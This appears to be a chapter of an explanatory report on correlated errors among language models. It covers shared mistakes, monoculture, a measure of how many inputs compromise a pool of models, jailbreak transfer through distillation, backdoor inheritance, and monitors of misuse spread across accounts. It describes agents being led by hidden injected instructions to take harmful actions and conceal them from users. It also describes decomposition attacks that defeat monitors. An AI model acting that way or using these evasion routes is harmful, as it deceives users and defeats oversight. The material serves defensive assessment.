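Many applications don't choose one model's answer but average several estimates, for example of a price or a risk. Suppose that *N* models have errors with the same variance *s*², and that the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The variance of the average contains *N* terms for the models themselves and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for the pairs, each divided by *N*²:

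[ *N* *s*² + *N*(*N* − 1) *r* *s*² ] / *N*² = (1 − *r*) *s*² / *N* + *r* *s*².

Adding models shrinks the first part towards zero. The second part, *r* *s*², stays the same no matter how many models there are.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated both parts in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then measured the variance of the part of each model's trading that the price gap did not explain. This variance was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models.

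Even an unlimited number of these models would average out the remainder only about as well as two independent models, which would reach 0.021 / 2 = 0.0105. Ten of these models would reach 0.0111, so almost all the benefit comes from the first few. The remainder isn't always an error, since a model that holds back because prices are volatile may be acting sensibly.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, while whether two models came from the same provider made no detectable difference. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

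The same formula gives the number of independent models that a group is worth:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) *r*].

The limit for a very large group is 1/*r*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this measure to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models screened software for cryptographic functions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

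| Task | Models | Correlation | Worth in independent models | Limit for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 7 | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Screening software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Estimating quantities | 15 | about 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Human annotators on Kohli's sentences scored 5.8, so the ambiguity of the sentences cannot explain the whole correlation between the models.

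The forecasting correlation of 0.77 probably overstates shared mistakes, because some of it reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three forecasters who each correctly gave 50% for every toss in a series of coin tosses would therefore have identical errors, and a correlation of 1, without having made a mistake.

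### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong, and the questions fall into four equally common kinds. In the first case, all three models get one kind wrong, and a different single model gets each of the other kinds wrong. In the second case, all three models get one kind right, and a different pair gets each of the other kinds wrong. In both cases, every pair of models is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so the correlation is zero. But all three fail together on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

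Chen directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2.3%. In Kohli's study, nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

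Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures. Chen gave the models 79 science questions with and without answer options. Without options, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong, and with options there were none. Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 50 models guess independently among four options, the chance that they all miss is below one in a million. Assessors of applications that produce free text should therefore not rely on multiple-choice results.

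Voting cannot repair these failures, and it can also discard correct answers. In the Colombian law test, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. If 15 voters were each right 75% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

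### A simulated market

To test how correlated behaviour affects a whole system, Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a single asset. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. Copies of one language model, which saw a noisy estimate of the true value, replaced a growing share of them. The researchers ran each combination of settings five times.

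When traders had sound information, prices were more accurate if more of the traders were language models. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more strongly against a wrong price. Similar behaviour helped here because all the traders pushed the price in the right direction.

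The researchers then gave every trader the same eight pieces of false commentary in each round. The comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. The average pricing error now grew with the share of traders that were language models, and reached five to seven times the error of a market with only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of its orders when the commentary was neutral.

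The experiment used one artificial asset and three runs for each combination of settings. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the commentary. The researchers also did not give each trader a different false story, so the result does not separate the effect of shared misinformation from the effect of bad information in general. Real markets also contain people who would profit from correcting the price. The experiment is better evidence that one false source can mislead many applications at once than that different models are dangerously alike.

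### How a better shared algorithm can make decisions worse

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nobody interferes with it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and the other chooses from the remaining applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

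Suppose two dental clinics choose from three applicants, only one of whom is suitable. A clinic's own interviews rank the suitable applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does 70% of the time. Otherwise, an unsuitable applicant comes first and the remaining two follow in random order.

If both clinics hold interviews, the clinic that chooses first hires the suitable applicant 60% of the time. When it makes a mistake, the other clinic has two applicants left, and its own ranking puts the suitable one ahead 70% of the time. The chance that one of the clinics hires the suitable applicant is

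0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%.

If both use the algorithm, the clinic that chooses first succeeds 70% of the time. When it does not, the other clinic hires whoever comes second in the same ranking, which is the suitable applicant only half the time:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%.

When both clinics use the more accurate algorithm, the result is worse because the second clinic no longer makes an independent judgement. Each clinic still has a reason to use it. Switching to the algorithm raises a clinic's chance of getting the suitable applicant from 44% to 50.5% if the other clinic holds interviews, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if the other clinic uses the algorithm. Both clinics therefore switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

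Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the private rankings are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The theorem guarantees only that some shared algorithm has this effect. In the clinic example, the effect occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 76%. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough that sharing it improves the overall result.

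### Objections to the case against monoculture

Raghavan later took a more favourable view of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written with the philosopher Brian Hedden (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). In response to the fear that a shared algorithm will exclude some people from every job, they argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one however many algorithms there are. A shared algorithm may exclude different people, but it is easier to inspect for discrimination than the combined effect of many separate ones.

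A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select a quarter of the applicants for interviews, and about 20% of the applicants got no interview at all. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would have got none. But this comparison overstates the role of error, because accurate models should reject some of the same unsuitable applicants. Hedden and Raghavan would add that an interview has limited value to someone who doesn't get the job.

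Hedden and Raghavan also object that the theory compares algorithms with people whose mistakes are independent. Real recruiters share prejudices, such as favouring attractive applicants and disfavouring people with foreign accents. Market forces should also limit the harm, because a firm can gain by finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that, when firms are free to choose between shared and independent rankings, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best achievable.

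Their most practical proposal is to combine many algorithms into one that everybody uses. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared average of all the firms' estimates selected the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. However, the simulated estimates had independent errors. With the correlations measured among language models, an average would contain much less information than an average of the same number of independent models.

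Hedden and Raghavan consider lack of exploration the strongest objection to monoculture. If a shared system underrates an option early on, nobody tries it again and the mistake persists. In their simulations, separate groups that learned only from their own experience identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared all its information.

Most of these arguments apply poorly to security because they concern competition for a fixed number of places. If a shared algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job, but no spam filter becomes stricter to compensate for a shared error that makes 1,000 others accept the same fraudulent message. The point about human error does apply, because an assessor should compare a group of models with the people or software that would otherwise do the work rather than with ideal independent judges.

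### Whether people adopt the models' errors

Correlated errors would spread further if people who consult different models came to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He selected 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the community's forecast before the launch with its forecast at least three months later.

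The forecasts had moved slightly towards what the models later predicted (a correlation of 0.20), but this could happen without any influence, because both people and models should move towards the truth as news arrives. Once Spiro allowed for the actual outcomes, he found no significant influence from the models (*p* = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated, so it cannot rule one out. Metaculus users were much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

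People and models may make similar errors without copying each other. Before ChatGPT launched, Metaculus users already tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with the models having learned human misjudgements from human writing. However, the correlation is based on only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared after the launch.

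As indirect evidence from finance, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This would happen if investors relied on the same models, but other events in the same period could have had a similar effect.

### When a shared error becomes a security problem

A shared error becomes a security problem, rather than just a reliability problem, when an adversary can predict where the models will fail or cause them to fail.

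All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If many people used such models to decide their bets, someone who knew about this error could profit by betting against them, without attacking any computer system. In the simulated market, an adversary could also trigger the error by placing false commentary in a news source that all the traders read.

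If an adversary can test inputs in advance, the rate of shared errors also determines how many attempts it takes to find an attack that works. For example, two fraud filters might miss 10% and 5% of fraudulent messages, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. About 2.5% of ordinary fraud would then get past both. A fraudster with copies of both filters could test messages until one passed both, which would take about 40 attempts on average, and then send only that message. If the filters' errors were independent, the search would take about 200 attempts, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

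Correlated errors also help a fraudster who can test only the weaker filter. A message that passes it has about a 25% chance of passing the other, compared with 5% if the errors were independent. These figures assume that the fraudster picks from ordinary messages. A message designed to defeat one model may work on others much more or much less often, so error rates on ordinary questions cannot replace testing how many models the same attack compromises.

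## Measuring how many models the same attack can compromise

Attackers can deliberately look for mistakes that models share. Someone who finds a *jailbreak*, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, can try it on every other model within minutes. If a few jailbreaks work on most models in use, one attacker can compromise applications that have no supplier in common.

### What success rates and transfer rates leave out

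Security tests of language models usually report one of two figures. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks prepared for a particular model that compromise it. The *transfer rate* is how often an attack prepared for one model also works on others. Neither figure measures how many different attacks an adversary needs to compromise a whole group of models.

Two groups of models can have the same attack success rates but require different numbers of inputs to compromise. For example, in one group of six models, one input might compromise models 1 to 3 and another models 4 to 6, so an adversary needs two inputs. In a second group of six, one input might compromise models 1 to 3, while models 4, 5 and 6 each require a separate input, so the adversary needs four. In both groups, the success rate on every model is 100% and the best single input works on half the models. Each extra input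 takes time to find and gives the providers another chance to notice the attack.

### Counting the inputs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure that counts the inputs directly. It starts with a *model pool*, a defined set of *M* models that the assessor examines together, and one harmful request. The attacker may alter the request within a fixed limit. *Systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR) is

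SAR = (fewest distinct inputs that together compromise a chosen share of the pool) / *M*.

A model counts once, no matter how many of the inputs compromise it. If no set of inputs reaches the chosen share of models, SAR is 1 by definition. A low SAR means that a few inputs are enough to compromise that share.

Suppose a pool has six models. Input A compromises only models 1 to 3, input B only models 3 to 5, and input C only model 6. No other input compromises any of the models.

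| Share of the pool | Models to compromise | Inputs needed | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | A or B | 0.17 |
| 80% | 5 | A and B | 0.33 |
| 100% | 6 | A, B and C | 0.50 |

Since 80% of six is 4.8, the attacker has to compromise at least five models. Inputs A and B are enough, because A works on models 1, 2 and 3 and B works on models 3, 4 and 5. To compromise all six, the attacker needs all three inputs, because only A works on models 1 and 2, only B on models 4 and 5, and only C on model 6.

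The lowest possible SAR is 1/*M*, which is 0.17 for six models and 0.05 for twenty, so an assessor who compares pools of different sizes should also report the number of inputs. SAR also gives every model equal weight. If model 6 served 900 of 1,000 applications, input C alone would reach 90% of them, although it adds only one model to the count. An assessor with a dependency map can correct for this by counting applications instead of models. SAR does not measure how hard each input is to find, which may take a minute in one pool and a month in another.

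### Why the estimate is only an upper bound

With three known inputs, it is possible to check every combination. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the inputs that work, and finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally hard even with a list. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a *greedy* procedure. It searches for an input that compromises as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it reaches the chosen share. If a search fails on all the remaining models together, it tries them one at a time.

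The greedy procedure can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose it first picks an input that compromises models 1 to 4, then needs one input for model 5 and another for model 6, for a total of three. The pool may also have an input that compromises models 1, 2 and 5 and another that compromises models 3, 4 and 6. Those two would have been enough, but the procedure did not pick either one first because each compromises only three models.

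The search can also miss inputs that exist. Suppose a single input could compromise all six models, but each search finds an input that compromises only about half of the models it could. The first input might then compromise three models, the second two of the remaining three, and the third the last one. The estimate would be that three inputs are needed to compromise all six models, when one is enough.

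Both errors make the estimate too high. The inputs that the procedure finds do work (assuming that the program judging the models' answers is right), so the true minimum cannot be larger than the estimate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If every search reaches at least a fraction *α* of the models that the best input would reach, the estimate is at most

1 + ln(*τ*) / *α*

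times the true minimum, where *τ* is the number of models to compromise. For six models this factor is 2.8 with a perfect search and 4.6 with *α* at one half. Nobody can observe *α*, so the formula cannot certify a particular result.

This complicates comparisons between pools. If the search works better on one pool than on another, the first will get a lower estimate even when the true minimums are equal.

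### Pools of models with a shared teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. The programs in the first pool differed only in their random starting values. Those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third differed in their design as well. The third pool had a clearly higher SAR than the others, although all three pools recognised at least 98% of digits correctly on average. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on labels from one shared teacher. This substantially reduced the number of inputs needed to compromise 85% of the pool, while the attack success rate on individual programs hardly changed.

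The language model experiments, published in October 2026, followed the same plan. The researchers estimated SAR for pools of six and eight models, then again after fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and once more after further fine-tuning on answers from Claude Opus. The table shows the mean number of inputs needed to compromise every model in the pool.

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
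|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

The total fell by 47% in the pool of six and by 29% in the pool of eight. Most of the fall came from the second teacher in the smaller pool and from the first teacher in the larger one, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

The researchers also tracked a pool of ten small models as they trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks a single model withstands, fell by 5.3%. SAR had dropped significantly after 5% of one pass through the training data, while individual robustness did not drop significantly until 15%. Someone testing the models one by one would have noticed the change later and measured a smaller drop.

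### How far to trust these results

The mean can fall even when models do not share more weaknesses. When the search fails to compromise the whole pool for a harmful request, its SAR is 1, which counts as six inputs in a pool of six. Suppose two inputs are enough for half the requests, and the search fails on the other half because of one resistant model. The mean is 4. If fine-tuning makes only that model easier to break, so that three inputs now compromise the whole pool for those requests, the mean falls to 2.5, although the other five models share no more weaknesses than before.

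This objection applies less to results at lower coverage. To compromise half the pool of eight, an attacker needed 2.0 inputs on average before fine-tuning and 1.4 after fine-tuning with both teachers, a drop that one resistant model cannot explain. In the pool of six, the average could fall only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0, because an attack needs at least one input.

A model that already answers the unaltered harmful request also counts as compromised, so fine-tuning that only weakens refusals can lower the number. The language model experiments compare each pool with itself before training. Adding a pool trained for equally long on answers from several different teachers would help show whether the shared teacher matters or any similar fine-tuning has the same effect. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of hidden behaviours in distilled models, includes a control of this kind, in which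 students learn from the same prompts without a teacher.

The pools also differ from commercial services. All the models were open, and for most tests the attacker had full access to their internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model do not have. The six original models in the smaller pool had received no safety training, so their results provide little evidence about how distillation affects the safeguards of finished products. The main results come from one family of attacks, which add computer-generated text to a request. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with other methods, but one of those comparisons used 25 requests for the original models and 22 separately chosen requests for their descendants.

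Some details are inconsistent. The Claude teacher model is Opus 4.6 in the main results and Opus 4.5 elsewhere, and for some models the training text is only "attributed to" Claude. The results table refers to 100 harmful requests from one collection, but the settings for the same attack list 25 from another. These discrepancies don't overturn the findings, but somebody should repeat the experiments before regulators or insurers rely on the exact percentages.

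### Why some attacks work on many models

Other research makes it more plausible that distillation spreads weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer to a second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented ordinary text similarly.

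To measure this similarity, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others that a model places closest to it internally. Two models are similar if their lists of neighbours largely match. Attack transfer was never weak between very similar models. It varied widely between dissimilar models, so low similarity does not guarantee safety.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately changed how similar two models were. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones so that it kept its safeguards. In one of three student-teacher pairs, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so a provider that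 watches only for harmful requests would not notice this kind of copying.

This is better causal evidence than a comparison of existing models, but it covers only a student and its teacher. The SAR of a pool depends on whether several students of one teacher come to share weaknesses with each other. That seems likely if they all become more similar to the same teacher, but the experiment did not test it.

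How many models an attack can compromise also depends on the kind of attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on the input, such as text, from attacks that alter a model's internal numbers. They prove that if two simple networks give identical outputs but arrange their internal numbers differently, any input that fools one must fool the other, whereas an internal change that harms one will usually not do the same harm to the other.

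Real language models roughly followed this pattern. Internal attacks on independently developed models mostly failed on other models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. This is a security reason to mark common ancestors on a dependency map. This reason applies mainly to models that people run themselves, because customers of a hosted service can usually send only inputs. Text attacks can transfer between models, but often do not. In tests on models that handle text and images, a single text attack's success rate on other models ranged from 0% to 100%, and it tended to be higher on models built on the same language model.

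### Attacks from strong models and from weak ones

Transfer between two models can also depend on the direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead agents through instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also concealed this from the user in its final answer. About 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

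The organisers then ran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The selection included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. An assessor therefore learns little about how many weaknesses a weak open model and a strong model share if attacks collected on the weak one fail on the strong one. Attacks that beat the strongest model in a pool are a better starting point, although they are harder to find.

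One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers train models to follow instructions. The figures may overstate how often attacks transfer between models without being adapted, because participants could modify an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Some attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally compromised, so a single failed attempt does not prove that a model is immune.

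### Which weaknesses a student inherits

Students do not inherit every flaw from their teacher. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The trigger made the teacher refuse to answer 99% to 100% of the time. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused at most 3% of the time, even with the most effective trigger. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token refused far more often, at rates of 19% to 85.5% when they were trained on ordinary instructions.

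Knowledge passed from teachers to students much more easily than backdoors did. When the teachers had trained on a set of difficult science questions, students trained only on the teachers' written answers to unrelated prompts gained 4.8 percentage points on similar questions. This is probably because training on the questions slightly changes many of the teacher's answers, while a backdoor does not change answers to prompts without the trigger.

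*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) also reports that most existing backdoors do not reach student models, but it presents one that does, using words common in training text. Mansurov and colleagues used a similar trigger and still saw almost no transfer through written answers, so the details of the design evidently matter.

An outside developer who distils a commercial model usually gets only its written answers. Deliberately planted, narrow flaws are therefore less likely to spread this way than broad habits of interpreting text. Angell and colleagues found that these broad habits are also what matters for jailbreaks.

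### Leading models that did and did not fail

Some commercial models are much more vulnerable than others. In June and July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models with 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques and 500 that an expert had selected. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak *universal* if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. This definition concerns many requests to one model, whereas SAR concerns one request to many models.

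| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert selection | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay. The automated judges missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

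A count of zero does not prove that a model is secure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could still be about 0.3%, or roughly 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against robust models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had found a way past the safeguards of every leading system they examined, although the time needed had risen for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Models also change quickly. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

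The leaderboard counts the attacks that work on each model, and these totals imply some overlap. The expert selected 500 attacks, so at least 385 + 231 − 500 = 116 of them worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though perhaps in different fields. If a model counts as compromised once a universal jailbreak exists for any field, one of those attacks compromises half of the four models, and SAR at 50% coverage is 0.25. No tested attack worked on a third model, so the estimated SAR is 1 at 75% coverage or more.

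Whether this high value is reassuring depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to disrupt applications at many providers has to get past the robust models as well, but one who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that gives them and can move on after a refusal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest leading models that an attacker can reach. When an attacker needs only one model, the cost of breaking the weakest one is a more useful measure than SAR.

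Much of the robustness of the Claude and GPT models probably comes from safeguards around the model. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on layered defences, such as separate filters for requests and answers. Davies found that differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model because a provider can test and replace them without retraining it. The pools in the SAR experiments had no such layers, so weaknesses that open models share may not carry over to hosted services built on similar models. But if several providers adopted the same filter, it would become a shared component, and an assessor would have to include it in the dependency map and test the models with it in place.

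## Detecting misuse spread over many accounts

The filters that protect hosted models usually check one request or conversation at a time, so they can miss harm spread over many requests, such as the fraudster's 300 payment reminders, each requested from a different account. If honest bookkeepers request 300,000 similar reminders on the same day, any one reminder has about a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, however closely a filter examines it.

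A *stateful monitor* evaluates each request together with earlier requests. It might detect that 300 new accounts paid with the same card, or that all their reminders listed the same bank account.

Such a monitor can add up weak evidence. Suppose a misuser is 1.2 times as likely as an honest customer to send each request in a campaign. If one account sends 30 such requests, and each is independent evidence, a misuser is 1.2<sup>30</sup> ≈ 237 times as likely as an honest customer to have sent them all. If 30 accounts send one request each and the monitor cannot link them, the ratio for each account is only 1.2. If honest customers send each request as often as misusers do, the ratio is 1 however many requests there are. Only the combination of requests can then reveal the misuse, and the monitor can detect that combination only if it can link the accounts.

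### What to group, keep and count

The simplest method is to group requests by account, but this fails when one person has many accounts or many people share one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account through which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated them as one person could attribute one customer's requests to another. Any relay that merges its customers' identities creates this risk. Payment details and network addresses can connect accounts, but the staff of a hospital share those too. Grouping requests by similar content doesn't require knowing who sent them, but it puts unrelated people in the same group.

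Keeping requests for longer lets a monitor catch slower campaigns. If a campaign sends one request a day for 300 days, a monitor that keeps requests for 30 days can compare at most 30 of them at once. But keeping requests longer means storing more of customers' text. The provider can keep only the most suspicious requests, though these may be among the most private, such as a patient's question about an overdose. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps nothing, and Anthropic reports that some users of concern abused such agreements.

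The monitor can count similar requests, which takes little computation, but this would make a class of pupils with the same homework look like a coordinated campaign. Adding up suspicion scores instead avoids some of these errors. A third method is to check whether the answers would together complete a known harmful task, which requires a list of such tasks.

Finally, the provider must decide when and how to act. Waiting provides more evidence, but the harm may happen in the meantime. Wrongly refusing a request may delay a customer by a minute, while wrongly closing an account could leave a dental clinic without its booking assistant.

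### Monitors that follow one customer or conversation

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared monitors with and without memory. It tested whether they could recognise harmless-looking requests derived from biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

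A standard filter that judged single requests scored only 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on the same kind of misuse. The researchers then saved up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's 10 to 400 and had a model judge them together. A larger model scored 0.71 on single requests and 0.86 on the saved requests. The smaller trained filter improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so saving requests helps little if the judge cannot use them well. False alarms still increased considerably when misusers also sent many ordinary requests. The method assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person.

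A monitor can correctly detect misuse but raise the alarm too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In the harmful transcripts, the researchers marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the task, and credited a monitor only if its first alarm came within that stretch. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on tasks spread over several harmless-looking requests. But all the monitors did poorly at raising the alarm within the marked stretch, even though its median length was 10 messages. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of benign transcripts, which would be far too many for a large public service. Each transcript was a single conversation, so the benchmark did not test whether a monitor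 can link activity across accounts.

### A monitor that compares accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups conversations by content, whichever account they come from. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Comparing this list with every earlier conversation would be too slow, so the system compares it with the centre of each existing group. It adds the conversation to the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.

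The system keeps each group's suspicious requests. A second language model reviews them if the new request has a high score, or if the highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 3, ten requests with scores of 0.35 would trigger a review, although none would do so alone. Reviews are rare enough that about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

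The researchers mixed simulated cybersecurity misuse with ordinary coding and web conversations. The table compares their monitor with one that has access only to the current conversation.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
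| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the higher ratio, the new monitor could also catch 85% of campaigns, but it then refused something in 4.3% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations to catch as many campaigns.

These are real improvements, but a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of its harmful requests, so the rest of the campaign may have continued. The advantage also shrank as benign traffic increased, and a real service probably has far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

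Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, so the monitor now checks several groups at once. Ambiguous requests had also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them in different accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone determined to misuse a model can still hide the evidence.

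### When the provider cannot link the accounts

Grouping by content works best when few honest customers ask for the same things as the misuser. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which many do.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. One person may control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers may each need one answer for ordinary work. If the provider sees the same requests, times and account details in both cases, its monitor has to treat them the same way, so it must risk either blocking strangers' ordinary work or giving one person all three answers. Analyzing the requests more closely doesn't help, because their text is identical in both cases.

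To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. The tasks need 365 separate functions. The researchers also collected 11,393 *matched benign requests*, which ask for the same functions for harmless purposes. To count as successful, a monitor had to reduce misuse reliably while blocking at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

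None of the ten policies they tested met this goal. One was a baseline with no defence, and eight were monitors that a provider could deploy, including a version of Brown and colleagues' monitor. In the main test, the best deployable monitor within both limits let 97.6% of harmful tasks succeed. Four others stayed within the limits but blocked few or none of the parts of harmful tasks. On kinds of task new to the monitors, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of harmful tasks succeed at the first attempt, and 100% when misusers could retry once.

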